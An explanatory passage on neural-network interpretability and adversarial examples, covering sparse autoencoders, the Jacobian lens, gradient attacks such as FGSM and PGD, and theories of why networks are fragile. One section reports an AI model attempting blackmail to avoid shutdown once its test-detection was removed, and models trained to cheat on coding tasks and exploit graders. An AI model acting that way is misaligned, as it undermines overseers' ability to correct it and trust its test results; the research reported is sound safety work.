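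Rudin's proposal is much harder to apply to pictures and sound. A single pixel, or one of the thousands of measurements in a second of recorded speech, means nothing by itself, so a readable list of their weights doesn't explain a model's decision. Something has to turn these numbers into beaks, wheels or syllables before a person can follow the rule, and so far deep networks do that best. Text is easier than pictures and sound but still difficult. Words do have meanings, and word counts were enough for a usable spam filter, but "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and no readable model comes close to today's language models at writing text.

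Rudin nevertheless includes computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, and researchers have kept trying to build them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show which patches of a picture its answer depends on. It also applies the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, and the classifier's maps change substantially, as they should. A map built into the classifier is better than one added afterwards, but a birdwatcher who learns that one patch counted towards "sparrow" still has to guess which feature of the patch mattered.

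### Dictionaries of hidden features

For large language models, much of the effort has gone into the third remedy, which is to work out what the network is doing inside. Because of superposition, researchers look for directions across many units instead of reading units one by one. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the values in one layer of the first. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it works. An encoder turns the layer's values, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of them zero. A decoder holds one direction for each place in the list. It multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original values. Training minimises

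‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes large numbers in the list, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the texts that produce the highest numbers at a given position in the list and label that position, for example "legal terms". They hope that each learned direction matches a feature the network uses.

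The earlier example of three features in two units shows why the match can fail. A French text that mentions a dog sets the two units to 0.5 and 0.87. A faithful dictionary represents this as 1 for French plus 1 for dog, so the second term of the loss is 2λ. A dictionary with an extra direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) represents the same values with a single 1, so the term is λ. Both reconstruct the values perfectly, but the second has the lower loss, so training favors it even though the network has no separate feature for French texts that mention dogs.

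Korznikov and colleagues measured how often dictionaries miss real features by creating data whose features they knew. They combined 3,200 features in 100 units, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which most researchers would consider respectable. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common, and the fourth found 43%. This is a problem for using dictionaries to anticipate rare failures, because they mostly miss the rare features.

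They then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and trained autoencoders with some parameters held at or near random values. If the usual scores measured real discoveries, these restricted versions should have done much worse than fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained versions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. One of the restrictions is milder than it sounds, because it lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves some room to learn. Even so, an interpretability score of 0.90 is much weaker evidence of real discoveries when a partly random autoencoder can score 0.87.

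A dictionary should also come out roughly the same if someone trains it again. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of several models by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, then checked whether the same features reappeared when the dictionary was retrained from different random starting values. In GPT-2, an early language model, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. Two auditors who each trained a dictionary on the same model could therefore produce almost entirely different lists of its most important features.

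Delisle and Tan trace this to a single direction that dominates the layer's values and that autoencoders can build from many different combinations of features. The same direction inflates the usual measure of quality. In Qwen-2.5-7B it accounts for almost 99.9% of the variation, so a dictionary can miss a third of the rest and still score about 99.96%, which was the reported score. When the researchers removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. This is a real improvement, but the share of features that recurred across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68%.

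Sparse autoencoders may be useful even if they are not accurate in every detail. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 tasks in which a simple classifier has to detect something from a language model's internal values, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, the researchers chose the best of five standard methods, then checked whether results improved when autoencoder features were added as another option. In ordinary conditions, the features were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The features also did not help in harder conditions, where an early warning would be most useful. They gave no meaningful advantage with scarce data, imbalanced data or wrong labels, and plain logistic regression did better on eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for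 example by being in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses, and they cite earlier work in which autoencoder features helped find and remove bias in a classifier. But there were few such successes, and most rested on a single example.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these problems as part of a wider pattern. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. In a similar demonstration, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a language network with random weights and finds internal values that seem to track whether a review is positive. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in random networks.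 The paper recommends that researchers also run every method on a randomised copy of the network and report how far the results differ. This takes little extra work and would stop researchers from publishing some explanations of networks that have learned nothing, but it would not show which of several explanations of a trained network is true.

### Following one answer through the layers

Circuit tracing tries to connect features into a chain of steps. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation, run a single prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. They draw the larger contributions as a diagram. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the diagram might lead from "webs" through "spider" to "8". The researchers then suppress a feature in the original network to see whether the answer changes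 as expected from the diagram. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the AI platform Hugging Face, mentions the best-known example, in which Anthropic traced hidden reasoning steps, planned rhymes and multilingual processing in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Interventions like these are stronger evidence than a label on a feature, but they can miss important parts of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that when researchers disable one route through a network, another can take over, making the disabled part look unimportant. Exhaustive studies of toy networks have also found many incompatible circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well.

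*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, takes a different approach, called the Jacobian lens. It identifies the words that a model's internal values make it more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in its values alters the final layer and average the result over a thousand texts. This is the same arithmetic as the gradient, applied inside the network. They combine the average with the model's normal output step to turn the values in any layer into a ranked list of words. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of such rates of change.

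On the spider prompt, "spider" appears in the lists for the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with one hidden step of this kind, such a swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that the words often reflect something the model uses, but other processing does not depend on them. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model gave French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

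In a staged safety test, Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the word lists early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words and ran the test again. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

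Of everything here, this comes closest to predicting a failure before it happens. A tester who saw only the outputs would have recorded a perfect score, even though the good behaviour depended partly on the model detecting the test. No real user removes directions from a model, and doing so may disturb other things as well, so the 7% shouldn't be read as a forecast. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

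The lens also revealed faults that researchers had planted. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and on 40 ordinary coding requests its word lists contained terms such as "fake" and "secretly" that were nearly absent from a normal model's. Another had learned to exploit quirks in the system that graded its answers, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even on neutral prompts. In both cases the researchers knew the fault and which words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would face thousands of lists, some of which would contain a sinister word by chance or because the text is about something sinister.

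Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens misses ideas that take more than one vocabulary item to express, and that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through these words at all. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company has released code and a demonstration for models with public weights, so outsiders can test the method on those models. They can't run it on Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. An applicant whose loan Claude helped to refuse would have to rely on Anthropic for the word lists. Even with the lists, she might see "risk" near the top without knowing which entry in her file had put it there.

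## What an adversarial example is and how one is made

Explanation methods rarely show in advance where a network will fail. An attacker who has the network's weights can find failures without them, by using the gradient to search pictures close to one the network gets right. The attacker first has to decide what counts as close and what counts as a failure.

### The search as a formula

Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, y its correct label and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ, with one number for each number in x, that solves

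maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. x + δ is an adversarial example if the network labels x correctly but mislabels x + δ, and a person still sees the original content in x + δ.

The formula does not check whether a person would still give the changed input the same label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers assume a small enough change leaves the true label the same. The loss is also only a stand-in for a wrong answer. If an attacker lowers the score for "cat" from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the model still classifies the input as "cat".

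Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", instead chose a wrong label first and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss for the chosen label, adjusting the weighting until the network gave that label. They got AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, to label a variety of pictures "ostrich" with a typical change of about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

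Both versions are still used, and both rely on distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, requires a very small distance between the natural picture and the altered one. A fixed budget makes it easier to compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

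### How big a change is

Researchers mostly use three measures of the size of a change to an input. The first, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. The second, ℓ₂, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The third, ℓ₀, is how many numbers changed.

They can disagree badly. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The table compares two ways of changing such a picture.

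| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The changes are almost the same size when measured by straight-line distance. The white dot's largest change to a single pixel is 32 times bigger, but the dot changes only about a thousandth as many pixels.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. With up to 17 options for each of an image's 3,072 values, the number of allowed pictures can be 3,780 digits long, which is too many to try, so attackers use the gradient.

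None of the three measures matches human vision. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. People would hardly notice, but for most pictures the change is large by any measure in this family. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits based on these measures poorly match real threats, but defend them as a minimum test because a network that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

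### A thousand small pushes

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Some weights are positive and some are negative, their average absolute value is 0.05, and one picture scores 0.3.

An attacker who knows the weights may change each input by 0.01. She lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one, so all 1,000 changes lower the score. Together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5, to −0.2, and the answer is no longer "cat".

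Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01. The chance of matching the attacker's pattern exactly is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.05, each change moves the score by 0.0005, and the total shift is typically about 0.0005 times the square root of 1,000, or 0.016. The picture still scores roughly 0.3. For a shift of 0.5 to be typical, the random changes would have to be about 0.32 per input instead of 0.01.

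For n inputs with average absolute weight m, a directed change of ε per input moves the score by εmn, while changes of the same size with random signs move it by about εm√n. The ratio is √n, so it grows with the size of the picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so directed changes move the score about 388 times as far as random ones.

The argument for directed changes comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also tested it on real digits. A linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a directed change of 0.25 per pixel. A change of a quarter of the full range is plainly visible, but digits in the MNIST collection are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

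### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each input, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For a small enough change, though, the gradient does the same job. If gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with input i, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every δᵢ takes the full ε, with the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

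x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the list of all the gᵢ. The size of each gᵢ drops out and only its sign matters. One backward pass through the network supplies all the signs at once.

The earlier change of 0.1 to each pixel of the two-pixel picture was a fast gradient sign step, but it was too small to change the answer. The left pixel started out 0.5 brighter, and there are only two pixels whose changes can add up, so an attacker would have to change each one by more than 0.25.

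In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues took a picture that GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each of the picture's many numerical values by 0.007. People could see no difference, but the network now labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On its own, the added pattern looked like coloured static, and the network's top label for it was "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

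The panda is weaker evidence of a practical danger than its fame suggests. Goodfellow explained in a later post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. It existed only in the more precise numbers that the researchers gave directly to the network. An attacker who had to upload an ordinary image file would presumably have needed a slightly larger change, because rounding would have erased this one.

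The method worked on whole test sets, not just on one picture. With ε = 0.25, a digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 pictures, a network misclassified 87.15%. Confidence scores would not have helped to spot these errors.

### Many small steps

The fast method relies on the gradient at the original picture. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so some of the signs may be wrong by the end of a large step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible attack, and credits Kurakin and colleagues with refining it by taking several smaller steps.

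The standard version of this is projected gradient descent. At each step the attacker recalculates the gradient, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, counting in steps out of 255. Take a value that starts at 100. If its sign stays positive, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the attacker sets it back to 108. If the sign then turns negative, because other pixels have changed in the meantime, the value drops to 106. The single large step could not have made that correction. (The name says "descent" because the attacker can equally well lower the negative of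 the loss.)

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist such changes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after one fast gradient sign step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. So it classified at least one picture in ten correctly after the fast method but not after the twenty steps. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack therefore makes a network look safer than it is.

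Even a long search may stop at a change that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The runs ended in many different places, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that attacks relying only on gradients were unlikely to do much better. This is good evidence about gradient searches, but it cannot rule out a rare and much more damaging change that such searches miss.

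### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A robust accuracy of 45.8% means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. To get a picture of a panda labeled "gibbon", for example, a targeted attacker lowers the loss for "gibbon" instead of raising the loss for "panda". Targeted attacks are harder, and a network may withstand them but still fail under untargeted ones.

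The threat model also determines what would refute a claim. Suppose a developer says a network withstands any change of ℓ₂ size up to 1.5, and a critic fools it by changing each value by up to 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, such a change can have an ℓ₂ size of 5.5. Carlini and colleagues would call the critic's result useful but not a break of the defence, because the developer didn't claim the network could withstand changes that large.

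An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights, and black-box if the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the results. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls anything in between "gray-box," such as an attack by someone who knows how the layers fit together but not the weights. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows everything except secrets that are easy to replace, such as a random number drawn afresh for each input. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, because a method that many people use rarely stays secret.

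Assuming a powerful attacker also makes sense when there isn't one. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Someone who searches for the failure is more likely to find it.

An attacker who doesn't have the weights can often estimate the gradient. If an online service returns its scores, she can increase one colour value in the picture slightly, see how the score changes, and repeat for the other values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, each gradient takes 3,073 queries, one for each of the 3,072 values and one for the original. If the service returns only a label, a slight change usually doesn't alter it. She can instead train a substitute network on the service's labels and attack the substitute, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF detectors.

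### When one network's mistakes work on another

The substitute method depends on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between several digit classifiers. A set of images that all fooled a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled their smaller network, with layers of 100, in 20.3% of cases. Images made to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one in only 6.6% of cases. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so even the lower rate reflects something the networks had in common.

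Those examples were also about as weak as possible, because the search minimized the change needed to fool the first network. Stronger changes transfer better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their answers. Changes of 0.25 per pixel, designed to fool one of the twelve, gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%. Designing them to fool the whole group raised the error rate only to 91.1%.

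Different models, trained separately, often make the same mistake, too. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. These shared errors are one of the main things a theory of adversarial examples has to explain.

Transfer is never certain, however. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and still classified 86.0% correctly when the changes were computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Changes computed on another resistant copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. An attacker with a poor substitute network may learn little about the target.

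### Failures of other kinds

The digit network's few mistakes on unaltered test pictures are ordinary errors, which nobody designed. A network can also fail when fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar background makes the pictures differ from its training data. Such a change may be much larger than an attacker's, but nobody has chosen it to do the most damage.

Poisoning is also deliberate, but the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data or the model itself so that training produces faulty weights. An adversarial example leaves the weights alone and changes only the input, which NIST calls evasion. Some attacks combine the two. For example, an attacker could add a small yellow square to some training pictures and label them all "cat", then put the same square on a picture of a dog once the model is in use. NIST calls this a backdoor attack.

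Networks also give confident answers to images that contain no object. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of pure static to a digit network, which put more than half of its confidence on a single digit for 98.35% of them. The researchers call these inputs rubbish class examples. Such inputs reveal fragility, since a person would easily see that there is no digit, but they have no original content for an attacker to preserve.

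OpenAI describes adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines". Goodfellow uses transfer to argue that people do not share the weakness. If human brains made the same mistakes, pictures made to fool networks would be illusions for people too, and they are not. Later experiments have weakened that argument. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly. People may get the pictures wrong even with extra time if they were made by attacking networks trained for robustness.

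### Three awkward cases

A change within the budget can alter what the picture shows. An attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues use this to cast doubt on an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. No classifier can reach that accuracy on identical grey squares, so the attack in that paper must have missed much more damaging changes.

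The problem also arises at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, from a small study with human participants, that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their original label. People disagreed with the label "horse" for one such picture, but the formula counts a network as wrong if it gives the same answer as they did. Under the definition used here, such a picture is not an adversarial example, because the original content is gone. A robust accuracy of 100% would be the wrong goal, since the network would have to classify a picture as "horse" even when people no longer see one.

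A visible sticker on a stop sign can also produce an adversarial example, even though it far exceeds the usual ℓ∞ limit. A white sticker on red paint changes some colour values by nearly their whole range, about 30 times that limit, although it might fit within a limit on the number of altered pixels. A driver still sees a stop sign, so the result is an adversarial example if the sticker was meant to make the network err and does. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving change and treat it separately from changes that nobody can see. But if the attacker covers the whole sign with a picture of a different one, a driver would be misled too, so the network's answer is no longer the kind of error the definition describes.

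The last case is an unusual photograph that nobody has altered, such as one of a stop sign lying in the grass after a storm. A network that misses the sign has made an ordinary error. However, an attacker could search thousands of genuine photographs for one that the network gets wrong and submit it. Gilmer and colleagues would count that photograph as an adversarial example because the attacker supplied it on purpose, even though she didn't change it. The narrower definition used here excludes it. Under either definition, the pixels alone don't show whether an image is adversarial, since the same photograph could come from an attacker or a tourist.

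An unusual photograph is a problem for a developer whatever its source. A network could classify every test picture correctly under any change of up to 8/255 and still fail to recognize the fallen sign, because changes that small can't turn a photograph of an upright sign into one of a fallen sign.

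## Why adversarial examples exist

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why tiny directed changes fool a network when random ones don't, and why the same changes often fool other networks. Researchers first suspected overfitting, in which a network memorises accidents of its training pictures, but networks trained on different pictures would memorise different accidents, so adversarial examples should rarely transfer between them. Later explanations, more than one of which can be true, include near-linear behaviour, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, faint but real patterns in the data, and superposition.

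### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost like linear classifiers over short distances, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. This implies that a single step along the gradient should usually fool a network, which it does. It also implies that less linear networks should be harder to fool, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity.

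The linear account also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people can't see. It explains only how an attacker exploits those weights.

### Geometry in many dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point can lie close to any region that holds a fair share of the points, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs made of random noise, each with 3,072 values drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. However the errors were arranged, at least half of all inputs would lie within a straight-line distance of 2.33 from an error, and at least 99% within 4.65. A typical input has a length of about 55, so for at least half of inputs, a change of about 4% of that length could produce an error. With 150,528 values, the size of a colour photograph, the distances would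 be the same but the typical length would be 388, so a change of about 0.6% would be enough.

On this account, larger inputs should make a classifier more fragile. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence for this effect and extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks.

But photographs differ from random noise, and nobody knows whether they are spread out in the way the geometric argument needs. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which should be impossible if geometry alone ruled out robustness. Changes this small also don't fool people sorting the same photographs, at least when they have time to look.

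Other results concern the networks rather than the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, from February 2026, studies convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Its theorem covers untrained networks with random weights that give one of two answers depending on the sign of the output. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step on the image flips the answer, and the step's length does not grow with the size of the image.

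The proof relies on three facts that each hold with high probability: the output is not very large, the gradient is not very small, and the gradient hardly changes nearby. Suppose the output is at most 1, the slope is at least 1, and the slope changes by no more than a third within a distance of 2. If an attacker moves the picture 2 units downhill, the slope stays at least 2/3 all the way, so the output falls by at least 4/3, to below zero. This is an exact version of the linear explanation, since the network is nearly linear over the distance the attacker moves the picture.

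If most of the picture's values are well away from zero, the required change is on the order of the picture's length divided by the square root of the number of values, which is essentially the smallest change that could work. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had already shown that adversarial examples exist in such networks, but they were farther from the original picture, and the proof gave no way to find them. The newer theorem needs stricter assumptions. The number of layers must stay fixed, the layers can't widen much, and the units must use a smooth function, which excludes the common rule that sets negative totals to zero.

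A network with random weights hasn't learned to recognise anything, so changing its output doesn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The theorem still shows that fragility can exist before a network has seen any data, which counts against explanations that blame the data alone. But training changes the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover the trained networks that people use, so the "most" in the paper's title refers only to random networks.

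Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied trained networks. To map what a network counts as a cat, they started from static, followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the picture showed a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated in how many directions the resulting pictures varied, using the formula

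(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the pictures in direction j. If the pictures varied equally in three directions and not at all in others, the result would be 9/3, or 3. For each CIFAR-10 class in an ordinary network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of the same class it was about 10. If the network's "cat" pictures fill nearly all of picture space, some of them should lie very close to any picture of a dog.

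The true gap may be smaller than the difference between these two numbers. The searches start from static, which varies in every direction, and stop as soon as confidence passes 90%, so the samples probably keep much of the static's variety. Real photographs are also only some of the pictures that people would call a cat, which include drawings and grainy prints. Even so, the network calls static a cat, which a person wouldn't do.

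The hypothesis predicts that networks with lower-dimensional class regions should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this correlation across 18 networks, but it doesn't show whether lower dimension causes the robustness. In a simplified model, the typical distance from a random picture to a class region falls from about 22 to about 7 as the region's dimension rises. The usual limit on changes to a CIFAR-10 picture is 1.74, so in that model dimension alone doesn't bring the regions close enough.

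### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to real patterns in the images. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Ilyas described a hypothetical, very faint pattern that reveals the true class. A small change to the image can hide such a pattern or replace it with one from another class.

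Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats from dogs. An ear score averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign identifies the animal correctly 84% of the time. A texture score averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.02, so its sign is correct 99.4% of the time. If the two vary independently, the most accurate classifier adds the ear score to 125 times the texture score and is right 99.6% of the time. An attacker who can change each score by 0.1 cuts its accuracy to about 2%. The same attack would reduce the accuracy of a classifier that used only the ear score from 84% to 82%.

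Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The texture score is useful but not robust. The question is whether real photographs contain many features like it.

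In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter its own training pictures. They picked a new label for each picture, then changed the picture in 100 small gradient steps to make the network give that label, keeping the total change within an ℓ₂ size of 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size would shift each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A picture labelled "deer" might therefore still look like the cat it originally showed.

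They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures with their new labels, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In a harsher version, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so all cats were labeled as deer. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal groups, with a budget of 3.

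| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The 43.7% is lower but more striking, because a network that had learned only what people can see in those pictures would call every cat a deer and get almost nothing right. The new network must have learned from the faint changes instead, and since what it learned also applied to normal pictures, those changes could not have been meaningless noise.

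Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the faint patterns. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered by an attack so that the network learns to resist it. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same values in the robust network's second-to-last layer as the training picture did. Ordinary training on these new pictures gave a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 21.9% within the 0.5 budget, compared with 95.3% and zero for ordinary training on the original pictures. The training data therefore strongly affect robustness. But ordinary training on the new pictures gave less than a third of the 70.9% robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

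The features account explains transfer well. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks should find many of the same ones. The researchers trained five network designs on the altered pictures with shifted labels. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by attacks made on the original network.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on normal pictures. He argues that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors, which carry information about what that model has learned. His argument makes the experiment's result less surprising but doesn't refute it. The new network in that experiment could get the information only through changes that people can barely detect, so those changes must have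 carried something useful.

Ilyas and colleagues also report two findings that limit the claim. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that did not transfer and could not teach a new network to classify normal pictures. So some adversarial examples are just bugs, and useful faint features are only one cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are real, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels. A pattern that helped only such networks might come more from the training method than from the pictures.

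### Interference between stored features

Superposition could explain how a network turns faint changes into large errors, because raising one feature also changes the readings for others slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.095, as they might with 1,000 features in 100 units. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.05, in whichever direction helps, the target's reading moves by 100 × 0.05 × 0.095 = 0.475, nearly half of what the target itself would produce. Ordinary pictures rarely contain so many interfering features at once, so training puts little pressure on the network to prevent this interference.

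Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2022 that superposition was linked to adversarial vulnerability. In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested the link by intervening in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks to pass 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were present, from always to one time in ten. They then changed each input by 10% of the average input's length to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Reconstruction generally worsened more in networks with more superposition, although the damage dipped where features sat in opposed pairs.

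Making the toy networks more robust through adversarial training reduced their superposition. Features in the ordinary networks overlapped about twice as much, on average, as those in the robust ones. The robust networks resisted attack even better than their reduced superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

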